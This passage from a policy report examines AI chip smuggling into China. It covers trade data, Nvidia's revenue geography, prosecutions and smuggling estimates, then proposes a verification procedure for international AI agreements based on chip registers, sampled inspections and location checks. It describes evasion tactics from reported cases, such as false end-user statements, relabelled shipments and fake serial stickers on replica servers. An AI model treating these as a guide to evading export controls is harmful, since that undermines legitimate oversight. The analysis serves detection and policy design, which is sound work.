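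Sellers could find out more about where their chips end up, but they have little reason to. Breaking export rules is a crime only if the exporter does it wilfully, and BIS is reportedly reluctant to impose civil penalties on a company that did not know about a violation. Grunewald and Fist argue that companies therefore do only the checks they need to avoid legal trouble, and often don't know where their chips go.

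### How one chip changes customs code

The Harmonized System (HS) classifies goods by what they are when they cross a border, so an AI chip's HS code changes as factories build it into larger products.

| What crosses the border | Usual HS code | What else has this code |
|---|---|---|
| A packaged chip | 8542.31 | Processors for phones, cars and washing machines |
| A chip on a circuit board | 8473.30 (computer parts) or 8471.80 (other computer units) | Ordinary graphics cards and many other components |
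| A server | 8471.50 | Office servers and desktop computers without a screen |
| Several machines sold as one system | 8471.49 | Other complete computer systems |

Export control officials classify goods under separate numbers. In the American system, 3A090 covers advanced chips and 4A090 covers the boards and computers that contain them. Published trade statistics do not include these numbers.

Suppose a company in Arland exports circuit boards carrying 800 AI chips to Bessia for $20 million. A factory in Bessia builds the boards into 100 servers and exports them for $30 million. An analyst who tracks only computer parts sees $20 million of boards enter Bessia and none leave, while an analyst who tracks only servers sees Bessia export servers it never imported. Both sets of statistics are correct, but only serial numbers can link the exported servers to the imported boards.

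This makes trade between Taiwan, Malaysia and Singapore hard to interpret. Taiwan makes chips and assembles servers, Malaysia assembles electronics and has many new data centres, and Singapore is a trading hub. If Taiwan's exports of computer parts to Malaysia double in a year, Malaysian companies may be building more data centres, assembling more servers for other countries, or passing chips on to China. A better test would be to subtract Malaysia's exports under all the codes from its imports, then check whether its data centres have enough electricity to run what remains.

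Customs entries for GPUs arriving in Hong Kong are just as ambiguous. Nvidia says in its filings that it warehouses a substantial portion of its products there for distribution, but traders have told the *Financial Times* that merchants in Malaysia, Japan and Indonesia often send Supermicro servers or Nvidia processors to Hong Kong before taking them across the border to Shenzhen.

Price is more useful for identifying AI servers than pressure transducers. The values and quantities in *Diversion and resale* (2026), an estimate of chip smuggling by the research group Epoch AI, imply a price of roughly $25,000 to $34,000 per chip. Eight chips would therefore cost $200,000 to $270,000, far more than an ordinary office server. A small shipment of servers in this price range probably contains AI chips, though the price does not show whether the sale was lawful.

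This test fails if the sender lies about the goods. Chinese chip sellers have told reporters that they relabel shipments as tea or toys, and they would presumably declare a price to match.

Trade data have exposed large-scale diversion before. A Nikkei Asia analysis of customs records, cited by Grunewald and Fist, found that shipments of American chips of many kinds from China to Russia rose from $51 million in 2021 to more than $570 million in 2022, despite sanctions. An elevenfold rise just after the sanctions began is hard to explain by legitimate trade. A rise in a country's AI chip imports would be weaker evidence of diversion, because those imports have been rising quickly almost everywhere.

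### Nvidia's sales to Singapore

The best-known discrepancy in the AI chip trade appears in Nvidia's accounts, where revenue from customers with a billing address in Singapore grew tenfold in two years.

| Year ending in January | Billed to Singapore | Total revenue | Singapore's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $2.3 billion | $27.0 billion | 8% |
| 2024 | $6.8 billion | $60.9 billion | 11% |
| 2025 | $23.7 billion | $130.5 billion | 18% |

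The 18% is based on where Nvidia sent its invoices. Nvidia said that customers used Singapore to centralise their invoicing, and that shipments to the country made up less than 2% of revenue. A Singaporean minister, Tan See Leng, put the share at under 1%, according to TrendForce's *Singapore States Less Than 1% of NVIDIA's Revenue Tied to Physical Shipments* (2025). Grunewald and Fist, however, treated the 18% as exports to Singapore. They doubted that Singapore and its neighbours needed so many chips, and concluded that a reasonable share was going to China.

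Most of the apparent discrepancy therefore came from comparing bills with deliveries. Wccftech, a technology website, quotes a later Nvidia filing that supports this. In the first half of the next financial year, over 99% of the revenue from controlled data centre chips that Nvidia billed to Singapore came from orders by US-based customers.

Nvidia's figures for Singapore do not rule out chips going from there to China, though Wccftech concludes that they do. One percent of $130.5 billion is $1.3 billion, over three times the value of the servers in Singapore's main fraud case. The figures could also be accurate and still leave out every server in that case. The servers came from Dell and Supermicro, and Nvidia would have recorded the chips in them as sold to the server maker or its supplier.

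Outsiders can no longer follow this series because in late 2025 Nvidia began to sort its revenue by the location of the customer's headquarters, which it considers a better guide to the geography of its sales. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* also applies the new method to earlier years, so revenue for those years has been published with two geographic breakdowns.

| Year to January 2025 | By billing address | By customer's headquarters |
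|---|---|---|
| United States | $61.3 billion | $77.5 billion |
| Singapore | $23.7 billion | Not listed separately |
| Taiwan | $20.6 billion | $23.6 billion |
| China, including Hong Kong | $17.1 billion | $25.0 billion |
| Other | $7.9 billion | $4.4 billion |
| Total | $130.5 billion | $130.5 billion |

The figure for China rose by $7.9 billion although no chips had moved. Chinese companies with billing addresses abroad probably explain the difference. Such purchases can be lawful, because the total includes gaming products and other chips that did not need a licence.

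Customers with headquarters in Taiwan accounted for $42.3 billion of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2026, but Nvidia estimates that 76% of its data centre revenue from them was for end customers in the United States and Europe. The rest was for end customers elsewhere, including any in Taiwan. Checking that estimate would require the server makers' delivery records.

### Megaspeed's imports and inventory

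A comparison of imports with inventory is stronger evidence, because both figures describe goods. Bloomberg, as quoted by Epoch AI, reported that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company with data centres in Malaysia, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, worth at least $4.6 billion. Nvidia had catalogued Megaspeed equipment equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs. The gap is about 50,000 GPUs, or 37% of the imports, worth about $1.7 billion at the average import price.

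This resembles nuclear material accounting, in which inspectors compare what a plant should have with what they find. The gap could still have innocent causes. Some GPUs may have been in warehouses, in transit or at sites that Nvidia had not catalogued, and Megaspeed may have lawfully resold others. The two totals may also be based on different counting methods, since Bloomberg describes the second only as an equivalent number. Megaspeed could also have rented its chips to Chinese customers over the internet without sending any to China, which American rules generally allow.

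Epoch AI notes that Megaspeed's chief executive is under scrutiny for close ties to China, but its model includes the possibility that none of the missing GPUs went there. A list of serial numbers from each site would reduce the discrepancy faster than further debate about the totals.

An inspector's count can also be too high. The Information reported in 2024 that a company in eastern China had ordered about 2,400 Nvidia H100 GPUs for $120 million. A broker in Malaysia helped it set up a shell company with a website and an email address, then rented space in a data centre to house the GPUs in case Nvidia inspected them. The GPUs went to China some weeks later. Until then, the invoice, the customs entry and the results of an inspection would all have matched.

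### Prosecutions in the United States and Singapore

The largest prosecution concerns employees of Supermicro. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people over the diversion of servers worth $2.5 billion. They allege that a front company, which they call Company-1, bought the servers at the defendants' direction and that brokers took most of them to China. They allege that $510 million worth of these servers reached China in April and May 2025.

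According to the indictment, Company-1 could not have stored or used so many servers. Comparing its orders with the size of its premises would have raised doubts without anyone tracking a shipment. BIS put a hold on Supermicro's shipments to the company long before the charges became public, so officials had noticed something by then, though it is less clear which record they noticed it in.

In Singapore, the disputed record is the end-user statement. Police allege that between November 2023 and February 2025, three executives of Aperia Group falsely told server suppliers that one of the group's companies would use the machines. *Сінгапур висунув нові звинувачення у справі про шахрайство з чіпами Nvidia* (Sizov, 2026) names the suppliers as Dell, Supermicro and Asus. Prosecutors have not accused the suppliers or Nvidia of wrongdoing. *Exec pleads no guilty in Singapore over alleged smuggling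 of Nvidia chips* (Hess, 2026) reports that one of the executives, Alan Wei, pleaded not guilty in July 2026.

Chua (2026), in *Nvidia chips case*, reported charges against four companies that month and the seizure of assets worth 56 million Singapore dollars. Early investigations had traced Dell and Supermicro servers through Singapore to Malaysia. Prosecutors allege that Wei paid for much of a 55-million-dollar house with the proceeds, so payment records are now part of the case.

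In November, a fifth person in the case, Shi Bingzhe, faced 41 charges. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) describes Shi as a director of a Singapore company and gives the number of servers as 917. If each held eight GPUs, that would be 7,336 GPUs.

| Accused | Alleged conduct | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro employees, United States | Selling servers to a front company that sent most of them to China | $2.5 billion, about 80,000 chips |
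| Aperia executives, Singapore | Naming a false end user | $250 million, about 10,000 chips |
| Li Ming, Singapore | Fraud and fraudulent trading | $140 million, about 5,600 chips |
| Shi Bingzhe, Singapore | Consenting to fraud in the purchase of servers | 917 servers |

*Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case* (Tan, 2026) lists the charges against all five people in Singapore. The chip numbers in the first three rows come from Epoch AI. The figures for Aperia and Li both work out at exactly $25,000 per chip, which suggests that Epoch AI calculated the chip numbers from the value of the servers, so it may be that nobody counted the chips.

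Smaller American cases include ALX Solutions, which Epoch AI links to about 1,600 chips, and what it calls the Janford Realtor case, with 400 older A100s. The Hao Global case is better established because it ended in a plea deal, according to which 1,776 H100s are believed to have reached China.

A false end-user statement passes from one company's files to the next, as the wrong invoice for the zirconium tubes did, so agreement between the files is weak evidence that the statement is true. Records of how the servers are used after delivery are more independent. Grunewald and Fist mention three signs that a cloud company might be a front: it requests little maintenance, uses little electricity and has few customers. The chip maker or its partners can see only the maintenance requests.

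Malaysia and Singapore stepped up their investigations into Nvidia AI chips in November 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. One firm central to the controversy announced an audit to account for all its restricted GPUs.

### How many chips smugglers have moved

Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers took about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, but thought the number could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. In October 2023 they had put the chance at 50% that the year's total would exceed 12,500. Between the two estimates, several news organisations reported on brokers who sold hundreds or thousands of chips at a time.

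Grunewald and Fist's model covers two routes. In the first, shell companies buy small lots from resellers, and the total is the number of vendors multiplied by what each sells in a year. In the second, one to ten cloud companies act as fronts, each ordering 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and sending on 40% to 99% of them. The model draws a random value for each input, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. Grunewald and Fist gave a 75% chance that only the first route was in use, 20% that both were, and 5% that reality was quite different.

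The inputs are so uncertain that the second route alone could yield 4,000 chips (1 × 10,000 × 0.4) or 990,000 (10 × 100,000 × 0.99). Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese websites and found 132 listings for restricted chips. If every listing had the average stock that some sellers claimed, the total would be about 100,000 chips. But some listings were probably fake, and several sellers may have advertised the same stock, just as several manufacturers may report the same enquiry for transducers.

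Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is roughly a third of all China's AI computing power. Because newer chips are more powerful, Epoch AI converts them to the number of H100s that would provide the same computing power.

One half of the estimate starts from alleged diversions totaling about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI lowers this figure because some allegations may be false or exaggerated, then raises it to account for undetected cases. The second adjustment matters more. Suppose that 130,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents reached China.

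| Share of smuggling detected | Implied total |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,300,000 |
| 25% | 520,000 |
| 80% | 162,500 |

Epoch AI's median estimate of the detection rate is about 25%, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. This is a reasonable guess, but chip smuggling may be easier or harder to detect than either. The starting figure is also uncertain because the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases make up about 90% of the alleged total, and neither allegation had been through a trial when Epoch AI published in April 2026.

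The other half counts sellers inside China, using a version of the CNAS method. It gives a median of 700,000, compared with 530,000 for the first half. Epoch AI averages random draws from the two and acknowledges that this narrows the final range.

| Estimate | Period | Median number of chips | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 136,000 | 17,000 to 772,000 |
| Aqib Zakaria, for the newsletter ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 378,000 | 191,000 to 1,012,000 |
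| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 466,000 | 211,000 to 1,086,000 |

These estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. Zakaria started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI used much of the CNAS method for its count of sellers. All three depend on the same few newspaper investigations. They are good evidence that at least tens of thousands of chips are smuggled each year, but they only weakly support any particular total.

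### The rules in December 2026

American rules mainly require licences, and require much less reporting of where chips go afterwards.

| Measure | Latest known position |
|---|---|
| Licence to export advanced chips to China | Required since 2022 |
| Licence for further countries, and for companies with headquarters in China wherever they buy | Required since October 2023 |
| Worldwide licensing under the AI Diffusion Rule | The government announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule |
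| Sale of H200 chips to certain Chinese customers | Licensed in February 2026, in small amounts |
| Reports of each chip's serial number, owner and location | Proposed by Grunewald and Fist |
| Location checks under the Chip Security Act | Before Congress in November 2026 |

The countries added in October 2023 include Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, but not Singapore or Malaysia. A seller in either of those two countries could therefore supply a local company without a licence, as long as the buyer was not headquartered in China and the chips were not going to China. A smuggler can use a false end-user statement both to hide the buyer and to avoid needing a licence, which would create a file that officials could check.

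In June 2026 the Commerce Department said it had closed a possible loophole through which advanced chips could reach countries under an American arms embargo via a third country. This comes from *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), a summary of NBC reporting by the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

Sales under the H200 licence would create better records than most chip sales. Nvidia must pay a 25% tariff when each chip enters the United States, and the chip must be inspected there before it can go to China. American officials would therefore have a customs entry and an inspection record, which they lack when a server goes straight from Taiwan to Malaysia. But by late February, Nvidia had earned nothing under the licence and did not know whether China would let the chips in.

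Grunewald and Fist drafted a reporting rule that BIS could adopt under its existing powers. An owner who moved or sold more than 100 controlled items abroad within three months would have until the end of the following month to report each serial number, the new owner, the new address and the dates. Like the limit on graphite in Annex II, the threshold would leave a gap. Ten shell companies could each buy 100 items and sell them on without reporting anything, and setting up such a company typically costs only a few thousand dollars.

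The Chip Security Act would require a way to check a chip's location. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. In mid-November 2026 it was one of three chip security bills under consideration for the annual defence bill (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Negotiations were still going on as of 18 November, with a final text due in December (Rehman, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026).

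Even if the Act passes in that form, its location checks may not begin soon. The committee's version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported chips. The department could choose inspections, statements by companies, or signals from the chips. With signals, a chip replies to a message from a computer at a known location, and the delay shows the farthest the chip could be from that computer.

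Supporters and opponents disagree about whether the signals would work, and both have money at stake. Three companies that develop location technology wrote to Congress in support. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet them. They did not put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment.

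Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, warns that the bill's inspection option calls for "periodic" audits, which could let an owner know when inspectors are coming. The Malaysian broker's GPUs, for example, only had to be in the rented data centre when Nvidia looked. Unannounced visits would make this trick harder, particularly if inspectors read the serial numbers and compared them with the seller's list.

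## How declared AI chip shipments could be checked against exporters' records

No treaty requires governments to declare their AI chips, but several groups of researchers have designed agreements that would. These agreements are usually meant to let rival governments limit or oversee the training of powerful AI models. Each government would want some assurance that the other had declared all its data centres. Shipment records could help provide this, because the chips in a hidden data centre must be made, sold and delivered by someone.

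*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four tasks: confirming that declared computing work is what the owner says it is, testing whether that work follows the rules, ruling out undeclared work in declared data centres, and ruling out undeclared data centres. Shipment records help only with the last task. Even if Arland's and Bessia's reports matched perfectly, inspectors would not know how the chips were being used.

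### Chip registers and the nuclear precedent

Most proposals include a chip register, a database of chips' identifiers and owners. Yonadav Shavit described a "chip owner directory" in 2023, as Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) note in *Verification for International AI Governance*. Another early proposal, *OHGOOD: A coordination body for compute governance*, pointed out that most manufacturers already give their AI chips serial numbers.

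Later proposals for a chip register covered trade in more detail. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that producers, sellers and resellers report transfers to the register. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes also recording each chip's past owners and declared use, and using software to flag any chip that reports from an unexpected region.

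*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven include a register of chip locations and six include tracking of chip production, but only two include measures to detect illegal chip trade. Comparing exporters' and importers' reports could help detect such trade.

These proposals draw on nuclear verification. Baker's team adapted an IAEA framework to AI. They also suggest tamper-evident cameras like the IAEA's, and checks of building designs to make sure that a data centre has no hidden rooms. Harack's team borrow the IAEA's distinction between a correct declaration and a complete one, but apply it to shared knowledge.

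A draft treaty by Scher and colleagues (2025), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, models its executive council on the IAEA's Board of Governors. The council would start with two members, the United States and China, each with a veto.

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) is the most systematic comparison and examines 24 IAEA tools. Data centre operators could file confidential lists of their hardware, much as nuclear plants list their material. Krawec rates the feasibility of this as low for now because no international body has the power to demand such lists. Krawec gives a medium rating to an equivalent of the Voluntary Reporting Scheme, but it would cover information about AI models instead of trade in chips.

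### A procedure for declared shipments

The procedure below combines published proposals with steps devised for this report by analogy with nuclear reporting. It assumes that Arland, Bessia and most chip-producing countries have joined an agreement, and that an agency receives their reports. The checks on exporters' papers are based on Avellar and Grunewald (2026). *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* covers methods that the United States could introduce within about a year.

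| Step | What happens | Where the idea comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the covered chip | Governments agree on performance and memory limits and publish a list of models | Performance unit: Scher and colleagues. Published list: new here |
| 2. Fix the fields and deadline | Both states report every serial number within 30 days of the end of the month | Serial numbers: Scher and colleagues. Deadline: new here, taken from nuclear material reports |
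| 3. Collect the reports separately | The importer scans the chips and files its report before the agency releases the exporter's list | New here |
| 4. Match | Software pairs the serial numbers and sorts the rest into types of exception | Register: several proposals. Types of exception: new here |
| 5. Query exceptions | The agency asks both states, then takes stronger steps if necessary | Stronger steps: Baker and colleagues. Asking both states: new here |
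| 6. Check exporters' records | Auditors trace a random sample of chips through sales and transport papers | Avellar and Grunewald |
| 7. Inspect | Inspectors look for a random sample of chips at declared sites | Baker and colleagues; Avellar and Grunewald |

**Defining the chip.** Scher's team measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents, using a figure called total processing performance:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

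MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add operations, in trillions, that a chip can do per second. The formula doubles it because each of these consists of two operations, a multiplication and an addition. An H100 does 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, counting multiplications and additions separately, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or 15,824.

The draft treaty requires governments to declare groups of chips above 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. This limit is reasonable for a data centre but poor for shipments, because a buyer could order a hundred parcels of 16 chips each. The procedure therefore counts every covered chip. If Anyone Builds It's *Article VI: AI Chip Production Monitoring* notes that current AI chips stand out for their large amounts of high-bandwidth memory, so a limit on memory would catch some chips that fall just below the performance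 limit. In doubtful cases it is safer to include a chip. *OHGOOD* points out that an agency can easily remove a chip from the register later but would struggle to trace one that nobody had registered.

Each entry in a report would give the chip's serial number and model, the sender, the recipient, the date, the transport document number, the address where the chip will be used, and the reason for the movement, such as a sale, repair or return. Arland's report on chips that leave on 12 May would be due by 30 June. Bessia would have to report every receipt without waiting for a request, as it does for uranium.

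The draft treaty would instead require governments to submit a full register within 120 days and update it at least every 90 days. They would also have to give 14 days' notice of any transfer, and the treaty's technical body would have to approve the transfer. Advance notice would let inspectors watch a shipment leave, but a planned transfer may change or be cancelled, so the agency would still need reports of what was actually sent and received.

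To keep Bessia from copying Arland's list, as it could with the rotor tubes, a chip agency could withhold the list until Bessia had filed. The agency couldn't stop the seller from emailing the list to the buyer, so Bessia's authority should require timestamped machine scans at the receiving site.

Most records could be matched exactly by serial number, without the scoring that the uranium prototype used for near matches. The software would sort discrepancies into four groups: chips exported but not received, chips received but not exported, chips with conflicting details, and duplicate serial numbers. If a question remained after both states had replied to the agency's queries, the agency could use measures that Baker and colleagues list for ambiguous findings: a focused investigation, more intrusive checks in one area, a temporary pause at a data centre, or a partial penalty.

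Auditors would first compare the licence, invoice, purchase order and end-user statement. They would then check these against the carrier's tracking data, the air waybill or bill of lading, and the warehouse's receiving log. Avellar and Grunewald think language models could do much of the reading. But they rate the method's effectiveness as low because companies can forge documents and conceal their owners. They would limit it to direct sales by American companies and their foreign subsidiaries, because following every resale would require access to company records in many countries. An international agreement could provide some of that access.

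### An export of 10,000 chips

Suppose a company in Arland lists 10,000 chips sent to Bessia in May, and Bessia declares that it received 9,200. The software finds all 9,200 serial numbers on the company's list and leaves the other 800 as exceptions.

| Status | Chips | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Received | 9,200 | Bessia's scans |
| In transit | 500 | The carrier's tracking data, then a receipt in Bessia's next report |
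| Returned | 150 | The same serial numbers in Arland's own import report |
| Unexplained | 150 | Nothing yet |
| Total | 10,000 | |

The entry for the 500 chips in transit should stay open only for a limited time, perhaps 60 days. Otherwise, a buyer could describe diverted chips as "in transit" indefinitely. The 150 returned chips were faulty, and the buyer sent them back before entering them in its records. Arland should report them as an import, and the manufacturer's warranty file should list them too. If neither record exists, these chips are also unexplained.

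The last 150 chips are only 1.5% of the order. At $25,000 to $34,000 each, the range implied by Epoch AI's smuggling figures, they would be worth $3.8 million to $5.1 million. If they are H100s, they are also more than nine times the draft treaty's limit for an undeclared group of chips.

The agency would first check the carrier's papers, because the carrier is less likely than the buyer or seller to have a reason to lie. If the papers show that 9,850 chips left Arland, the exporter probably copied the number from the contract instead of counting the crates. If they show that all 10,000 left, 9,500 have reached the buyer and 500 are still on the way, the agency would next check the buyer's warehouse log.

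Comparing only the totals could miss some discrepancies. Suppose 60 of the 9,200 serial numbers on Bessia's list do not appear on Arland's. The totals still differ by 800, but only 9,140 serial numbers match. After the agency subtracts the chips in transit and the returns, 210 of Arland's chips remain unexplained, and Bessia has 60 chips of unknown origin.

### Why inspectors need to see some of the chips

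Matching lists show that two parties reported the same serial numbers, but not that the chips reached Bessia or are still there. Inspectors would have to check that in person. Harack's team point out that the world already has millions of AI chips and that inspecting all of them frequently would be infeasible. Inspecting random samples would take far less work.

Suppose 5% of the 9,200 chips Bessia declared, or 460, are missing. An inspector who picks one serial number at random has a 95% chance of choosing a chip that is there. The chance of finding at least one missing chip in a sample of n is:

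1 − 0.95ⁿ

For 59 chips this is 1 − 0.95⁵⁹, or about 95%. Smaller diversions need larger samples for the same chance of detection.

| Missing from 9,200 declared chips | Sample needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 920 (10%) | 29 |
| 460 (5%) | 59 |
| 92 (1%) | About 300 |
| 16 (0.2%) | About 1,570 |

A sample of 59 is therefore likely to detect a large diversion but could easily miss a small one. To detect a loss of just 16 chips, inspectors would have to check about a sixth of the stock.

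The inspectors must choose serial numbers from Bessia's declaration and then ask to see those chips. Choosing from the racks would not detect missing chips, because every chip they picked would be there. They should also reveal the numbers only on arrival, so that the owner has no time to borrow missing chips from elsewhere.

Each server typically holds eight chips, so inspectors would do better to check one chip in each of 59 servers than to open eight servers and read all 64 serial numbers. Opening eight is more convenient, but if smugglers took whole servers, it amounts to a sample of eight, and the chance of finding a missing one falls to 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%.

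### How chips compare with nuclear goods

Chips are easier to match than uranium in some ways, but harder to find once they are missing.

| Point of comparison | Nuclear goods | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Plants rename, split and combine batches of uranium | Each chip can keep one serial number for life |
| Manufacturers | The Khan network involved 13 countries | A few companies make the most important parts |
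| Resale | Specialised equipment usually stays at one plant | Many small dealers buy and sell chips |
| Size | A full uranium cylinder can weigh more than a tonne | A van could carry 150 chips |
| Physical traces | Uranium leaves radioactive particles | Chips have no radiation signature |
| Remote use | A plant needs the material on site | Customers can rent chips over the internet |
| Older stocks | Most states have declared their nuclear material | Owners have never had to declare millions of chips |
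| Domestic production | Safeguards reports cover it | Chips that stay at home create no export record |

The small number of manufacturers is the greatest advantage in checking chip shipments. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Leaving aside legal, commercial and political obstacles, Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that governments could track every new AI chip from the factory, and could stop production if tracking failed.

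A chip's small size matters more once the chip has gone missing, because it makes the chip harder to find. Satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s. Bessia's 150 unexplained chips would need only about 0.15 megawatts and could run in an ordinary building. Chips might also leave no trace in a room that once held them, whereas uranium particles remained at the Kalaye workshop even after it was repainted.

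Renting out chips creates no discrepancy. A company in Bessia could honestly declare all 9,200 chips and let a customer in Corvia use them every day. Detecting this would require auditing how much computing capacity the company sells to each customer, which Avellar and Grunewald list as a separate method.

### Old stocks and chips made at home

A comparison of exports and imports misses chips that Bessia already had and those it makes for itself. To include them, the agency could adapt the balance that nuclear inspectors calculate for a plant:

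expected stock = opening stock + production + imports − exports − destroyed chips

Suppose Bessia starts the year with 40,000 chips, makes 5,000, imports 9,200, exports 3,000 and destroys 200. It should end the year with 51,000. If its register lists 50,600, then 400 are missing. A small difference in a uranium balance may be measurement error, but inspectors can count chips exactly, so any difference needs an explanation.

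Claiming that chips had broken could be an easy way to excuse a shortage, so Scher's team would count a defective chip as working until inspectors had certified its destruction.

The balance is reliable only if the opening figure is accurate. If Bessia hid 10,000 chips before its first declaration, its accounts could balance every year without revealing them. Using Epoch AI's data, Koopmanschap and Barten put the world's stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of these to particular companies. It attributed 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million to China. The rest belonged to smaller companies or unknown owners, with anywhere from hundreds of thousands to millions of chips in the unknown group.

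Scher's team argue that the danger from unmonitored chips depends on their number rather than their share of the total, so old chips can still matter even as manufacturers make more and better ones each year. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adds that running an existing model takes relatively few chips. Monitoring could give high confidence about that kind of use only if it covered virtually every relevant group of chips.

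### Protecting commercial secrets

Chip sellers would object that a complete list of shipments would reveal their customers and how much each one buys. Baker's team considers data on who owns chips less sensitive than data on how they are used, which can include a company's models and algorithms. They also point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. But those governments chose to disclose their own bases, while a chip agreement would need data from competing companies.

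Hashing could reduce how much exporters have to reveal. A hash is a short string that a computer calculates from a piece of data. The same data always produces the same string, but nobody can run the calculation backwards. Harack's team describe how a company could submit hashes of its records and later reveal a few records that inspectors choose. The inspectors would recalculate the hashes of those records to confirm that the company had not changed them since submitting the hashes. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that such tools could make AI agreements credible without exposing the secrets of states or companies.

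For shipments, Arland and Bessia could each hash their serial numbers, and the agency could match the resulting strings without seeing the numbers. Simple hashing would not be safe, because if serial numbers have ten digits, a single graphics card could hash all ten billion possibilities in seconds and find which one produced a given string. The seller and buyer would need to add the same secret key to each number before hashing it, and keep the key from the agency until an inspection.

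Hashing also makes honest errors harder to recognise. If someone types one digit wrongly, the two hashes look completely different, so an analyst cannot see that the numbers nearly match. Machine scans would prevent most such errors. Hashes, like the distributed ledger for uranium, would protect a record whether or not it was true.

### Collusion and copied serial numbers

If the seller and the buyer agree to leave the same 1,000 chips off their lists, comparing the lists won't reveal the omission, but the factory's records could. Suppose a manufacturer in Arland makes 100,000 chips in a quarter, owners in Arland register 70,000 of them, and exporters report 29,000. The other 1,000 have serial numbers but no declared owner. To hide them, the seller would also need the manufacturer's help, and each additional accomplice might talk. Baker's team would use whistleblower programmes and interviews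 to encourage people to come forward.

Inspectors can also be deceived about whether a chip is the one on the list. In the Supermicro case, American prosecutors allege that the defendants put serial number stickers on non-working replicas of servers that had already gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Checking the register for duplicate serial numbers would not reveal the deception, because the real chips are undeclared and each number would appear only once.

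Avellar and Grunewald therefore advise inspectors to check labels for signs of tampering and to check that the equipment works. They also suggest requiring the owner to send back a particular chip at short notice, which an owner who had only the label could not do. Nobody yet uses this test for export controls.

A secret key inside the chip could provide a stronger test. The inspector sends the chip a random number, and the chip uses its key to produce a reply that no other chip could give. Nvidia's H100 already has such a key. The key may not be secure, because researchers working alone on small budgets have broken the security features of several leading companies' chips. Manufacturers often cannot fix security flaws in chips already sold.

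### Checking where a chip is

The same kind of key could show which chip is answering a location check, in which a server times the chip's reply. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sends its request, the signal has covered at most 3,000 km there and back, so the chip is at most 1,500 km away. If Corvia's nearest border is 2,000 km from the server, the chip is not in Corvia.

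A slow reply reveals much less about the chip's location. If the reply takes 20 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 3,000 km away, or it could be nearby on a congested network. Using several servers in different places would narrow the area.

In the worked example, the agency could query all 9,200 declared chips every day, while its inspectors might check 59 of them once a year. If 9,100 responded in time, inspectors could start with the other 100. Chips often break down or go offline for maintenance, so a missing response alone is weak evidence that someone has moved a chip.

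Location checks would not help with the 500 chips in transit, which have no power or network connection. Some owners, particularly armed forces, keep their computers off the internet and would not want a foreign agency to know where those computers are. An owner might also refuse to install the necessary software on older chips. If someone copied a chip's key into a device near the server, the device could respond in the chip's place while the chip was in another country.

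Avellar and Grunewald rate the method as highly effective despite these gaps, and would use it as a first check before video or on-site inspections. This seems sensible for chips in commercial data centres. The method would be a poor substitute for inspections if a government had the time and skill to attack the keys.

### Keeping the definition up to date

Manufacturers can design chips to fall outside a definition, as Nvidia did in 2023 when it developed the H800 and H20 to comply with American export limits. An international list could go years without being updated to cover such chips, just as nobody had formally proposed to amend Annex II in 26 years.

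The draft treaty tries to avoid this by letting the head of its technical body change some limits immediately if a delay would be dangerous, including the size of the groups of chips that governments must declare. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the executive council approved it, and either the United States or China could veto it. A government whose companies had just designed a chip to avoid the limit would have a reason to veto it.

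Even an accurate definition may become less useful over time. Scher's team estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a project that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 1,100 in two years and 370 in three. Koopmanschap and Barten expect searches for hidden data centres to fail first as the numbers shrink, and tracking of new chips to hold up better. This is a reason to start recording shipments before many more chips are sold without a record.

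### When the exporter is also a rival

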